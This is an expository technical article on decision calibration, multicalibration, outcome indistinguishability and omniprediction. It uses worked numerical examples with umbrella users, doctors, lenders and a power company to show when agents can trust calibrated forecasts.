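| 2 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 | 40 / 40 |
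| 3 | 30 / 10 | 20 / 20 | 30 / 30 | 20 / 40 | 50 / 30 |
| 4 | 20 / 20 | 30 / 10 | 20 / 40 | 30 / 30 | 50 / 30 |

The predictions pass the classwise test for each of the four conditions. For example, groups 1 and 3 have a 30% prediction for melanoma, and their actual rates average (50% + 10%)/2 = 30%. But a doctor who treats patients only when their two predicted cancer probabilities add up to more than 70% would treat nobody, although everyone in group 1 has cancer.

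### A fully calibrated predictor for each agent

For an agent with one fixed loss, decision calibration is in a sense as good as full calibration. Zhao and colleagues prove that if a predictor is decision-calibrated for all losses with K actions, then for any one of these losses there is a second predictor that is fully calibrated, outputs at most K different values and leads to the same decision in every case.

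The construction replaces each prediction with the average prediction on its selected set. For the first umbrella user, 2% and 6% both become 4%, and 30% and 80% both become 55%. This gives one value per action, so at most K values. Each value is calibrated because the average prediction on a selected set equals the average outcome there. The decisions stay the same because, by linearity, if action a is at least as good as action b at every prediction in a set, it is also at least as good at their average.

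The new predictor is less informative than the old one, but the agent loses nothing because it ignored the extra detail. Another agent would divide the original predictions differently and get a different fully calibrated predictor. A single set of predictions can therefore serve many agents without being fully calibrated itself. The agents don't have to do the averaging, because best-responding to the original predictions gives the same actions.

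### The actions the agent did not take

If the family of losses is small, the definition of Zhao and colleagues can hold while the agent chooses badly. Suppose the family contains only the first umbrella user's loss, and there are two forecasts, each on half of the days:

| Forecast | Actual frequency of rain | Action | Expected loss | True loss | True loss of the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
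| 8% | 12% | leave | 0.072 | 0.108 | 0.088 |
| 40% | 76% | carry | 0.060 | 0.024 | 0.684 |

She expects an average loss of 0.066 and gets exactly that, because her two errors cancel. But she should have carried the umbrella on the 8% days. This weaker condition checks each loss only under its own best response. In their work on nonlinear payoffs, Tang and colleagues call it decision OI, for "outcome indistinguishability", and distinguish it from decision calibration.

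Noarov and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring unbiased predictions on each selected set from the start. For every payoff function on a stated list and every action a, the average prediction must equal the average outcome over the cases in which the best response is a. The agent can then also correctly calculate the average payoff any other action would have brought in those cases. In the two-drug example, the predictor would have to be right about the average cure rates of both drugs among the patients who get drug 1. If the list contains all payoff functions with K actions, this condition is the same as the one Zhao and colleagues derive. For shorter lists, it is stricter than theirs.

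It implies that the agent has zero swap regret, meaning that it could not have gained by replacing an action, wherever it took it, with some other action. The proof compares an action a with an alternative b on the selected set for a:

1. Payoffs are linear, so the average payoff of each action on this set is its payoff at the average outcome.
2. The average outcome on the set equals the average prediction, so the payoffs at the average prediction are the true average payoffs of both a and b.
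3. The agent chose a in each of these cases because a looked at least as good as b, so a is also at least as good at the average prediction.

So a really was at least as good as b on that set. Since this holds for every pair of actions, no swap could have helped. Step 2 fails on the 8% days in the table.

The proof also bounds the regret when the predictions are slightly off. Suppose that each entry of the prediction has a bias of at most ε on every selected set, measured as an average over all cases. Suppose also that a payoff changes by at most L times the largest change in any entry. The agent can then misjudge the chosen action's payoff by up to Lε and the alternative's by another Lε, so its swap regret over K actions is at most 2LKε. With three actions, L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.06. The economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra had connected full calibration with this kind of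 regret in the 1990s. Full calibration needs a check for every possible prediction, and the number of possible predictions grows exponentially with the number of entries, whereas the newer condition needs only one check per action and payoff function.

Kiyani and colleagues point out that a better rule can exist even when swap regret is zero. A swap treats all cases with the same action alike, while a rule that uses the whole prediction can treat them differently. Suppose the first umbrella user leaves her umbrella at home on days with forecasts of 4% and 8%, which are equally common. If it rains on 12% of the 4% days and none of the 8% days, the average forecast and the frequency of rain across these days are both 6%, and no swap helps her. She would do better by carrying the umbrella only on the 4% days, but she can't learn this from the guarantee and would have to discover it from records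 of past forecasts.

### Populations and uninformative forecasts

These guarantees, like those of full calibration, hold only on average over a population, so a hospital needs to know which population that is. Suppose the company tests its predictions on the pooled patients of two equally large hospitals, and a prediction of 20% corresponds to a true risk of 10% at one and 30% at the other. The predictions pass the test because the errors cancel in the pooled data, but each hospital misjudges its own losses.

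The constant forecaster is also decision-calibrated for every family, because it is fully calibrated. To keep predictions informative, Zhao and colleagues also require that recalibration not increase the predictions' squared error.

Many other decision-calibrated predictors lie between the constant forecaster and the true probabilities, and whoever makes the predictions can choose among them to serve their own goals. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal one for the forecaster's goals. One of its examples is a power company that publishes forecasts of grid strain to get households to save electricity.

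As an invented example, suppose the grid is under strain on 30% of days, the company knows in advance which days those are, and households save when the forecast is at least 50%. If the company tells them all it knows, they save on 30% of days. If it announces 50% on all of those days and on an equal number of calm ones, and 0% otherwise, they save on 60% of days. These forecasts are fully calibrated, and no household could do better by ignoring them. Calibration therefore limits how far a forecaster can mislead people, but the forecaster's interests can still differ from theirs.

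### How often the agent acts

A decision-calibrated predictor can also make an agent act far more or less often than it would if it knew the true probabilities. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are certain to repay a loan and half are certain to default, and the bank lends if the predicted probability of repayment is at least 95%. If nothing in the applications distinguishes the two groups, a calibrated predictor gives everyone 50% and the bank lends to nobody. If the bank knew the true probabilities, it would lend to half of them. The bank correctly expects to earn nothing, but the applicants who would have repaid are denied loans.

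Amit, Reingold and Rothblum (2025) show in *Accuracy vs. Accuracy* that better learning methods can't always solve this problem. They call a predictor decision-accurate if the agent's rule approves the same share of people using its predictions as it would using the true probabilities. Records of who repaid aren't enough to learn such a predictor, because they look the same whether everyone has a 50% chance of repaying or half are certain to repay and half are certain not to. The paper therefore lets the learner see the true probabilities of past cases. Even then, for a broad class of decision rules, there are populations for which no efficient algorithm can learn a predictor that is both coordinate-wise calibrated and decision-accurate. The theorem assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

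The bank example illustrates the proof. The bank rejects applicants whose predicted chance of repaying is 0% or 50% and accepts those at 100%, so its decision at the midpoint isn't the average of its decisions at the two ends. Suppose a secret key divides the applicants into two halves that look identical to anyone without the key, and one half repays while the other defaults. An efficient predictor can't tell new applicants apart, so any sizeable group given the same prediction contains about as many defaulters as repayers. To be calibrated, its predictions must therefore be close to 50%, and the bank rejects nearly everyone.

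Decision calibration for the bank's own problem leads to the same result. Whichever applicants the bank approves, about half will default, even though they must all have had predictions of at least 95%. The formal theorem doesn't cover a sharp cutoff, because it assumes that the rule changes gradually with the prediction. But the argument still works for the bank, because 50% is so far from the cutoff that small errors in the predictions don't affect the result.

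The bank could approve the right share of applicants by lending to each one with a probability equal to the prediction. Amit and colleagues prove that rules of this kind work whenever the predictions are right on average. In this case the bank would lend to half the applicants, but half of its borrowers would default.

A second theorem shows that the conflict arises even without a predictor. Suppose three quarters of the applicants will default, and the bank gains 1 from a borrower who repays and loses 1 from one who defaults. If the bank knew who would repay, it would lend to that quarter and gain 0.25 per applicant. An efficient method that can't tell the applicants apart but still approves a quarter of them gets 0.25 × (0.25 − 0.75), a loss of 0.125 per applicant, whereas rejecting everyone loses nothing. So an efficient algorithm can achieve the right approval rate or a good payoff, but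 not both, while a bank that knew the true probabilities could achieve both.

These are worst cases that rely on a population with a hidden key, and they don't show how often real data behave this way. A milder version of the problem can occur without cryptography. When the available information separates people poorly, calibrated predictions cluster around the average, and a strict cutoff approves too few people. If a bank has detailed records on one group and sparse records on another, it can reject many more good borrowers in the second group even though its predictions are calibrated for both.

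## How much can an agent lose by trusting a partly calibrated forecast?

Forecasts can be almost calibrated and still lead an agent to the wrong action every time. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 50.01% chance of rain on the half of days when it stays dry and a 49.99% chance on the half when it rains. Moving each forecast by 0.01 percentage points would make them all 50%, which is fully calibrated because it rains on half of the days.

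Suppose a walker gets a payoff of 1 for carrying an umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. Her best response is to carry it when the forecast chance of rain is above 50%, so she carries it on every dry day and never when it rains. She expects an average payoff of 0.5001 and gets 0. Doing the opposite each day would have given her 1, and a forecast of 50% every day would have given her 0.5.

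### Why thresholds make decisions fragile

Whether this forecaster looks good depends on the measure of error. Its distance to calibration, the average change needed to make its forecasts fully calibrated, is 0.0001. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a forecast and how often it rains on days with that forecast, is 0.5001.

The distance is small because forecasts that are too high cancel out nearby forecasts that are too low. But the walker's threshold lies between them, putting all the days with forecasts that are too high in one selected set and all the rest in the other, so the errors don't cancel within either set.

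A threshold does little harm when the forecast errors are small. If the true chance of rain were 49.99% on a day with a 50.01% forecast, the walker would lose almost nothing by carrying her umbrella, because both actions are about equally good near the threshold. She loses so much because the true chance on that day is 0%.

She can protect herself by smoothing her response. If she adds a random number between −1 and +1 percentage points to each forecast before comparing it with 50%, she carries the umbrella on 50.5% of the dry days and 49.5% of the wet ones, and her payoff rises from 0 to 0.495. The noisy forecasts are also much better calibrated. On 99% of days, the noisy forecast is one that could occur whether the day is wet or dry. It rains on half of those days, so these forecasts are off by at most about 1 point. The ECE falls from 0.5001 to about 0.01.

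The noise has to be wide enough to mix the two kinds of day but narrow enough to leave the forecasts usable. If the distance to calibration is ε, noise of width s adds an error of roughly s and leaves roughly ε/s of the days unmixed. The sum of these two terms is smallest when s is about √ε. Hartline and colleagues prove that suitable noise reduces the ECE of any such predictor to order √ε, and that no method that alters the predictions one at a time can guarantee a better order.

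Smoothing lowers the walker's payoff when the best response to the forecast is the right action. If it always rained on the 50.01% days and never on the others, the walker would get 1 by best-responding and only 0.505 by smoothing.

### Calibration decision loss

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure miscalibration by what it costs the people who act on the forecasts. An agent remaps a forecast if it replaces each value with another one before best-responding. The calibration decision loss, or CDL, is the most that any agent with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain on average by remapping. No remapping is better than replacing each forecast v with the actual frequency q(v) = E[Y | p(X) = v], so

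CDL = max over u of E[u(best response to q(p(X)), Y) − u(best response to p(X), Y)]

In the 50.01% example the CDL is 1, the highest possible value. It is 0 exactly when the predictor is fully calibrated.

For a single agent, the gain from remapping can be larger than its swap regret, because a remapping can treat two forecasts differently even when they lead to the same action, such as the 4% and 8% forecasts at which the umbrella user left her umbrella at home. The two quantities have the same maximum over all agents, since some agents have a separate action for every forecast.

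Hu and Wu relate the CDL to the older measure by

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 · ECE

The upper bound follows from the limits on payoffs. Suppose action a is best at the forecast v and action b is best at the actual frequency q. Each action's expected payoff changes by at most |q − v| as the probability moves from v to q, so b's expected payoff at q can exceed a's by at most 2|q − v|. Averaged over all forecasts, this bound is twice the ECE. For the lower bound, consider an agent that names a probability r and receives 1 − (r − Y)². It gains (q − v)² by remapping v to q, and the average of these squared gaps is at least the square of the average gap, which is the ECE squared.

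Forecasters with the same ECE can therefore cause very different losses. If it rains every day and the forecast is always 99%, the ECE is 0.01, and an agent with a threshold just above 99% can lose about 0.01 a day. Suppose instead that a forecaster uses every whole percentage from 2% to 100% equally often, and the actual frequency of rain is always one percentage point below the forecast. The ECE is again 0.01, but no agent loses more than 0.001 a day. An agent with a single threshold chooses the wrong action for at most one of the 99 forecasts. An agent with many thresholds chooses wrongly more often but loses less each time, because its payoffs must fit between 0 and 1.

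The CDL compares trusting a forecast with making the best use of that same forecast, so it doesn't show which of two forecasters an agent should prefer. Suppose a forecaster says 25% on days when it never rains and 75% on days when it always does, with both kinds of day equally common. An agent with a threshold just below 25% carries an umbrella every dry day and can lose about 0.17 a day compared with remapping. Yet Hu and Wu show that every agent does at least as well with these forecasts as with a constant 50%, whose CDL is 0. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) gives a similar example in which a miscalibrated predictor beats a calibrated one that always predicts the base rate.

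### Measuring the loss from a sample

Nobody can estimate the full CDL from a limited number of cases. Suppose the forecasts have so many decimals that no two are alike, so a tester sees each one only once, followed by rain or no rain. The chance of rain may be 50% whatever the forecast, or the decimals may completely determine the weather by some rule. The tester can't tell which is true from the records, but in the second case an agent that knew the rule could gain a great deal.

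Gopalan and colleagues therefore allow only remappings from a chosen family. The restricted CDL is the most any agent could gain with a remapping from that family. The number of cases the tester needs depends on the yes-or-no patterns that appear when an agent compares the remapped forecasts with a threshold. If the family can produce every possible pattern on any number of forecasts, no number of cases is enough.

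Allowing only gentle remappings, whose output never changes faster than the forecast, is as bad as having no restriction, for the same reason that the 50.01% forecasts were dangerous. The output of a gentle remapping can move very slightly above and below 50%, and a threshold agent can turn those small changes into any pattern of actions.

Non-decreasing remappings are much easier to test, because the remapped forecast crosses any threshold only once. Gopalan and colleagues also prove that isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method that fits a non-decreasing curve to past outcomes, does nearly as well for every bounded loss as the best non-decreasing remapping for that loss. But testing only non-decreasing remappings misses some harm. In the 50.01% example, such a remapping can't reverse the two forecasts. At best it can merge them, which gains the walker 0.5 instead of 1.

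Efficient tests of this kind protect an agent only against the remappings in the family. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) aims for a measure that bounds the harm to every decision maker and that a tester can still estimate from a small sample.

### Acting on a known bound

In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) work out what a doctor should do when she knows only that her forecasts are off by at most a certain amount. Treating a sick patient does 19 times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, so with correct predictions she should treat anyone with a risk above 5%. If her predictions may be off, should she also treat a patient with a predicted risk of 4%?

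Suppose that at every predicted value, the actual rate of illness is within 7 percentage points of the prediction. The true risk for patients at 4% is then between 0% and 11%. The value of treating them is proportional to the true risk minus 5%. She could miss out on up to 11 − 5 = 6 units of benefit by not treating them, or do up to 5 − 0 = 5 units of harm by treating them, so treating has the smaller worst-case regret. The two worst-case regrets are equal at a prediction of 3%, so 3% becomes her new threshold.

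In general, let t be the correct threshold for true risks and α the largest possible error. Far from 0% and 100%, a prediction can be too high or too low by the same amount, the two regrets balance at t, and the doctor should change nothing. When t is below α, the true risk can't fall below 0%, which limits the harm of treating. The regrets t and v + α − t are then equal at v = 2t − α. Rothblum and Yona prove that the worst case is always a population in which everyone gets the same prediction, so this comparison is enough. For t = 5% it gives:

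| Largest possible error | Treat if the predicted risk is above |
|---|---|
| up to 5 points | 5% |
| 6 points | 4% |
| 7 points | 3% |
| 8 points | 2% |
| 10 points or more | 0% (treat everyone) |

Near 100%, the adjustment reverses, and the doctor should treat fewer people. The adjustment matters most when the benefit and the harm are very unequal. In one published set of values for the early detection of colorectal cancer, a correct positive result brings 89 units of benefit and a false positive does 1 unit of harm. The threshold is 1/90, or about 1.1%, so a possible error of 2.2 percentage points is enough to justify the procedure for everyone.

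If the doctor knows only that the ECE is at most α, she must be even more cautious, because a small average error can include very large errors in small groups. With a treatment threshold of 5%, she should treat practically everyone once α exceeds about 5.3 percentage points.

Rothblum and Yona tested the adjustment on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. Their model's inputs didn't include whether a patient had suffered from a lack of oxygen, and it was much less well calibrated for patients who had. At some thresholds, using the model for these patients was worse than having no model. Adjusting the threshold to allow for an ECE of 0.2 removed nearly all of this harm. But when the model had plenty of training data, allowing for a large error made decisions too cautious and lowered their value. The doctor therefore needs a realistic bound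 on the calibration error, which the method doesn't provide.

### The best rule in the worst case

A bound on the error at every prediction is hard to establish when predictions are vectors, since someone would have to check every possible vector. Kiyani and colleagues start from a weaker kind of promise, that the predictions are right on average over certain sets. Let q(v) again be the true average outcome at the prediction v. The agent doesn't know q, but it knows which functions q would fit the promise. It looks for the selection rule κ that achieves

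max over κ of min over q of E[u(κ(p(X)), q(p(X)))]

where q ranges over all the functions that fit. If the promise is full calibration, only q(v) = v fits, and the best response is optimal. If there is no promise at all, the agent should ignore the prediction and take whichever action has the highest guaranteed payoff.

One might expect the agent to become gradually less cautious as the promise gets stronger. Kiyani and colleagues prove instead that best-responding is already optimal under decision calibration, in the form that requires unbiased predictions on each selected set of the agent's best response. The proof has three steps:

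1. Decision calibration makes the realised payoff of best-responding equal to its self-assessed payoff, S. This holds for every q that fits the promise, because with linear payoffs only the average outcome on each selected set matters.
2. One function that always fits is q(v) = v, which means that every prediction is correct. In that case no rule that reads only the prediction can earn more than S, because the best response is the best action at each prediction. So the worst-case payoff of any other rule is at most S.
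3. The worst-case payoff of best-responding is exactly S, so no other rule has a better one.

Further calibration guarantees don't change the answer. They rule out some functions q, but never q(v) = v, so all three steps still work. A single predictor can also satisfy the condition for many agents at once, and best-responding is then optimal in this sense for each agent. If the predictions are biased by at most ε on each selected set, averaged over all cases, best-responding comes within mLε of the optimum, where m is the number of actions and L limits how fast payoffs change with the outcome. With three actions, L = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.03.

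### When the bins don't match the decision

Developers often recalibrate a predictor by dividing its predictions into bins and making the average prediction in each bin equal the average outcome. This guarantee doesn't depend on any particular agent's choices, and it can be a mistake for an agent to best-respond, which means choosing the action that would be best if the individual prediction were correct. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the agent should instead choose the best action for the bin's average prediction.

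Suppose a bin contains forecasts of 4% and 14%, equally often, and it rains on 9% of those days overall. The umbrella user has losses of 0.1 and 0.9 and a cutoff of 10%. Her best response is to carry the umbrella only on the 14% days. The cautious rule is to leave it at home on every day in the bin, because the bin's average is below the cutoff.

| Rule | Average loss if both forecasts are correct | Average loss in the worst case |
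|---|---|---|
| Best response to each forecast | 0.061 | 0.131 |
| Response to the bin's average | 0.081 | 0.081 |

The best response does worst when all the rain falls on the 4% days. An agent that responds to the average loses the same amount however the rain is spread within the bin. The proof that this rule is optimal resembles the previous one, but it compares against a world in which the chance of rain is 9% on every day in the bin. In that world the forecasts give no information beyond the average, so no rule can beat responding to it.

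Decision calibration is the special case where the bins are the agent's own selected sets. Averaging the predictions within each of these sets doesn't change the agent's decisions, so acting on the averages is the same as acting on the original predictions. If the predictions are only guaranteed to be right on average over all cases, there is just one bin, and the agent should act on the base rate in every case.

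Ordinary training alone makes a model's errors uncorrelated with its predictions if the model has a linear last layer and training has minimised its squared error. This guarantee is usually weaker than decision calibration. Under it, the cautious agent best-responds to a shifted version of each prediction, and Kiyani and colleagues show how to compute the shift.

### What "optimal" leaves open

Even when the theorem on decision calibration applies, another rule may do better than best-responding in the world the agent actually lives in. The umbrella user gets forecasts of 4% and 8%, but it really rains only on the 4% days, so carrying the umbrella on just those days would cut her average loss from 0.054 to 0.044. But decision calibration guarantees only the average chance of rain over both kinds of day, which is 6%. Under the alternative rule, her average loss would be 0.084 if the forecasts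 were correct and 0.104 if all the rain fell on the 8% days. Leaving the umbrella at home gives an average loss of 0.054 in all three cases.

Best-responding is therefore the sensible choice for an agent that knows only the calibration guarantee. An agent that also has past records, or reasons to think some of these cases are implausible, may do better with another rule, because the worst-case analysis doesn't use that information.

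The theorem also takes the predictor as given, so it holds even for the uninformative constant forecaster.

### Room for steering

A forecaster with its own aims can choose whichever decision-calibrated predictor gets people to act as it wishes. The power company did this when it announced a 50% chance of strain on twice as many days as the grid was under strain.

Economists call such situations Bayesian persuasion. In the standard model, a sender commits to a rule for what it will reveal, and the receiver knows in advance how likely each state of the world is. Households can't know this for every combination of weather and demand. In *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, Tang and colleagues don't assume that receivers have this knowledge. Their receivers best-respond to the predictions, and decision calibration ensures that they have no swap regret.

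Their algorithm treats the forecaster's problem as a game. One player picks a predictor that serves the forecaster's goals, and the other raises the penalty on whichever calibration condition that predictor violates most. The average of the predictors over many rounds is nearly optimal. With a single receiver, the forecaster does about as well as a sender who knows the true distribution and chooses from the same class of predictors. In that case, the forecaster also can't serve its goals any better under decision calibration than under full calibration, because averaging the predictions within each set of cases where the receiver chooses the same action produces a fully calibrated predictor that leads to the same actions.

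A forecaster has more room to influence agents if its forecasts may be slightly miscalibrated. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) study how a forecaster should choose its predictions when its expected calibration error (ECE) is limited and agents still trust its forecasts. If the forecaster cares only about the agents' actions, the best predictor overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and is exactly calibrated in between.

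The power company, whose grid is under strain on 30% of days, can use such an allowance to announce a 50% chance of strain more often. Suppose households get a payoff of 1 for saving on a strained day or not saving on a calm one, and 0 otherwise. With full calibration, the company can get them to save on at most 60% of days. With an ECE of 0.05, it can announce 50% on 70% of days, although the grid is under strain on only 43% of those. The households' average payoff falls from 0.7 to 0.6. This loss of 0.1 is twice the ECE, the maximum under Hu and Wu's bound. The households would do better to ignore the forecasts and never save.

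## What if the selection rule uses more than the prediction?

Suppose a predictor gives every task a 70% chance of success. Half of the tasks are routine and succeed 90% of the time, and half are new and succeed 50% of the time, so 70% is right on average. An agent gains 1 from a success and loses 1.5 from a failure, so a task is worth taking if its chance of success is above 60%. If the agent takes every task, it expects to gain 0.25 per task, and on average it does. Now suppose a script already handles the routine tasks, so the agent takes only the new ones. It still expects to gain 0.25 per task, but it succeeds only half the time and loses an average of 0.25 per task.

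Decision calibration can't detect this problem if it covers only rules that use the prediction alone. All the tasks have the same prediction, so such a rule selects either every task or none, and 70% is correct for the full set. Zhao and colleagues note that their definition excludes rules that depend directly on the input x, and that studying those rules requires tools such as multicalibration.

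Agents often have information that the prediction leaves out, as the filters in Microsoft's advertising system evidently did. People also override predictions. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) describes two doctors who use the same risk score. One believes the score gives too little weight to high blood pressure, so she ignores it for patients with that condition. The other ignores it for everyone aged 65 or over. The first doctor needs a score accurate for patients without high blood pressure, and the second needs one accurate for patients under 65.

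### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated on every group in a chosen family, and the groups may overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed it as a standard of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They worried about lenders whose algorithms give everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability is the community's average, the predictions are calibrated within the community, but they hurt the members who would have repaid. The predictions should therefore also be calibrated on smaller groups, including any that a simple computation can pick out, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree.

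Let g(x) be 1 if a case belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average prediction in each group equal the average outcome:

E[p(X) | g(X) = 1] = E[Y | g(X) = 1]

Multicalibration requires the match at every predicted value v:

E[Y | p(X) = v, g(X) = 1] = v

The 70% predictor fails both conditions for the group of new tasks. A predictor that gives 90% to routine tasks and 50% to new ones satisfies both. The invented predictor below makes only two different predictions for 1,000 tasks and satisfies only one of the conditions.

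| Tasks | Prediction | Number | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 45% | 450 | 225 |
| New | 95% | 50 | 25 |
| Routine | 45% | 50 | 0 |
| Routine | 95% | 450 | 450 |

This predictor is fully calibrated, since 225 of the 500 tasks given a 45% chance of success succeed, as do 475 of the 500 given a 95% chance. It is also multiaccurate, since its predictions average 50% for new tasks and 90% for routine ones, matching the actual success rates. But an agent that takes only new tasks with a prediction above 60% expects to succeed 95% of the time and succeeds only 50%. Multicalibration on the new tasks would rule this out.

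Predictions can't be required to be calibrated on every possible group. Each single case would then count as a group, so the predictions would have to be perfect, and a small sample doesn't contain enough information for that. Some groups can also be identified only after the outcomes are known. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who, a year ahead, gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight of the days in the first city and on two in the second. The mayor of the first city complains that the forecasts for her two sunny days were much too pessimistic, but nobody could have known in advance which days those would be. A selection rule can't pick out such a group either, because the agent has to choose before it sees the outcome.

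### Turning selection rules into groups

A selection rule κ(x, v) that reads both the case and the prediction defines one group for each action a:

g_a(x, v) = 1 if κ(x, v) = a, and 0 otherwise

A case can enter or leave this group when its prediction changes, so the group is prediction-dependent. The idea is older than multicalibration. According to *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), a 2003 paper on forecasting called such groups "forecast based checking rules".

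As under decision calibration, the agent's self-assessed payoff equals its realised payoff if the predictions are unbiased on each of these groups:

E[(Y − p(X)) · g_a(X, p(X))] = 0 for every action a

A family of selection rules therefore becomes a family of groups. Twenty rules with three actions each produce 60 groups.

| Selection rule | Group on which the predictions must be unbiased |
|---|---|
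| Act if the prediction is at least t | v ≥ t |
| Act on all new tasks | x is new |
| Act on new tasks if the prediction is at least t | x is new and v ≥ t |
| Act if the prediction is at least t(x), a cutoff that depends on the case | v ≥ t(x) |
| Take the action with the highest predicted payoff | For each action a: v_a is the largest entry |
| Take the action with the highest predicted payoff after a known cost c_a(x) | For each action a: v_a − c_a(x) is the largest |

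With a cutoff rule, the cases where the agent holds back form a second group. If the payoff of holding back depends on the outcome, the predictions have to be unbiased in that group too.

The first and fifth rules use only the prediction, so decision calibration covers them. In the two-drug example, the group for drug 1 contains the cases where v₁ is larger than v₂, and the prediction for drug 1 was 0.3 too high in that group.

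Multicalibration on the group of new tasks covers the third rule for every cutoff t, because predictions that are right at each value separately are also right on average over all values above t. The fourth rule is harder if the cutoff varies a lot. Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022) encountered such rules in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* while looking for the most accurate way to approve or reject people under a fairness constraint, such as keeping wrongful approvals about equally common in every demographic group. Ten overlapping demographic groups can divide people into as many as 1,024 combinations, but Globus-Harris and colleagues show that ten numbers, one per group, are enough to set the cutoff for every combination. They require calibration on sets of the form v ≥ t(x), a condition they call joint multicalibration. Existing multicalibration algorithms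 need only small changes to achieve it.

If the stakes differ between cases, the predictions have to be unbiased after the agent weights each case by its stakes. Suppose that success is worth 3 on a new task and 1 on a routine one, and that failure is worth 0. An agent that trusts the 70% predictor and takes every task expects 0.7 × (3 + 1)/2 = 1.4 per task but gets (0.5 × 3 + 0.9 × 1)/2 = 1.2. It overestimates its payoff even though it doesn't select among tasks. The definitions of multicalibration that allow prediction-dependent groups usually let g take any value between 0 and 1, so g can represent such weights.

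Real predictors satisfy these conditions only approximately, and least closely for small groups. If the average above can differ from zero by 0.01 and the agent acts in 5% of cases, the predictions in those cases can be off by 0.01/0.05, or 20 percentage points.

### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, reached closely related conditions from cryptography. They ask whether an observer can tell the real outcome Y from the simulated outcome Ŷ. A test A is an algorithm that looks at a case and an outcome and answers 0 or 1. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if, for every test in the class,

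|Pr[A(X, Y; p) = 1] − Pr[A(X, Ŷ; p) = 1]| ≤ ε

The "p" in the brackets stands for the access the test has to the predictor. Dwork and colleagues illustrate four levels of access with the example of a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival.

| Level | What the board can use | Matching condition |
|---|---|---|
| No access | A patient's file and an outcome, which may be real or simulated | Multiaccuracy |
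| Sample access | Also the program's prediction for that patient | Multicalibration |
| Oracle access | Also the program's predictions for any other patients the board asks about | Stronger than multicalibration |
| Code access | Also the program's code | Stronger still |

A test that answers 1 when a task is new and succeeds shows why the first level matches multiaccuracy. With the 70% predictor, the test answers 1 for 25% of real outcomes and 35% of simulated ones. The 10-point difference is the share of new tasks (50%) times the bias on them (20 points). Conversely, any test without access to the predictor depends on only two groups of cases: those where it answers 1 if the outcome is 1, and those where it answers 1 if the outcome is 0. If the predictions are unbiased on both groups, the test gives the same answers on average for real and simulated outcomes.

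An agent's own selection rule also defines a test, which returns 1 if the rule chooses to act and the task succeeds. The test needs sample access because it must receive the prediction that the rule uses. In the table of 1,000 tasks, the test for the agent that accepts new tasks with a prediction above 60% returns 1 for 2.5% of real outcomes and 4.75% of simulated ones. A test that received the outcome and whether the task was new or routine, but not the prediction, would find no difference.

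Some agents need more than sample access. A doctor might base her decision on how the prediction would change if her patient were ten years younger. This requires oracle access, because her rule queries the predictor about a patient who isn't in front of her. Guarantees at this level and the one above it can be far harder to achieve than guarantees for sample access. Dwork and colleagues prove that sample access is still enough if an agent questions the predictor beforehand, keeps a short set of notes and then loses access, as long as the class of tests contains one version of the test for every possible set of notes. Ten bits of notes require 1,024 versions.

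Decision calibration is a special case of this framework. Its tests output a loss instead of 0 or 1, and they depend on the case only through its prediction. Tang and colleagues define it more broadly, allowing decision rules to be any function of x, but their algorithms cover only agents that respond to the prediction.

### One predictor for many losses

An agent can estimate its own payoff correctly and still do worse than a simple competing rule. An agent that uses the 70% predictor and takes every task expects to earn 0.25 per task, which is correct. A rule that took only the routine tasks would earn (0.9 − 0.1 × 1.5)/2 = 0.375 per task offered.

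An omnipredictor is a single predictor defined for a family of losses and a class of competing rules c(x), called hypotheses, which choose an action directly from the case x. For every loss in the family, best-responding to the predictor must do at least as well as the best hypothesis for that loss, up to a small error. For example, many hospitals with different losses could use the same predictor, and each would do at least as well, up to that error, as with the best small decision tree for its own loss.

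*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) derives this guarantee from two conditions. The first, decision OI, requires accurate loss estimates for each agent's own best response. The second, hypothesis OI, requires each competing rule's simulated loss to equal its true loss. The proof follows the "no regret" argument for decision calibration, but replaces the best response to another loss with a competing rule. If each simulated loss is off by at most ε, best-responding is at most 2ε worse than any competing rule. The 70% predictor fails hypothesis OI for the rule that takes only routine tasks, because that rule's simulated payoff is 0.125 and its true payoff is 0.375.

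Each condition uses either the prediction or the competing rule, but never both together, so the two are easier to satisfy than multicalibration. Full calibration implies decision OI. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) shows that decision OI for all losses at once is equivalent to a form of calibration that tests the predictions only at cutoffs. Hypothesis OI is a form of multiaccuracy. If the competing rules choose between two actions, it is enough for the predictions to be right on average overall and among the cases in which each rule would act. Gopalan and colleagues call the combination of full calibration and multiaccuracy "calibrated multiaccuracy".

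The predictor in the table of 1,000 tasks satisfies this condition for the groups of new and routine tasks. An agent with a cutoff of 60% takes the tasks predicted at 95% and earns 0.4375 per task on offer, more than the 0.375 it would earn by taking only routine tasks. But the guarantee doesn't extend to rules that combine the prediction with the type of task. Taking only the routine tasks predicted at 95% would earn 0.45 per task on offer. An agent that takes only the new tasks predicted at 95% expects to gain 0.875 per task taken but loses 0.25.

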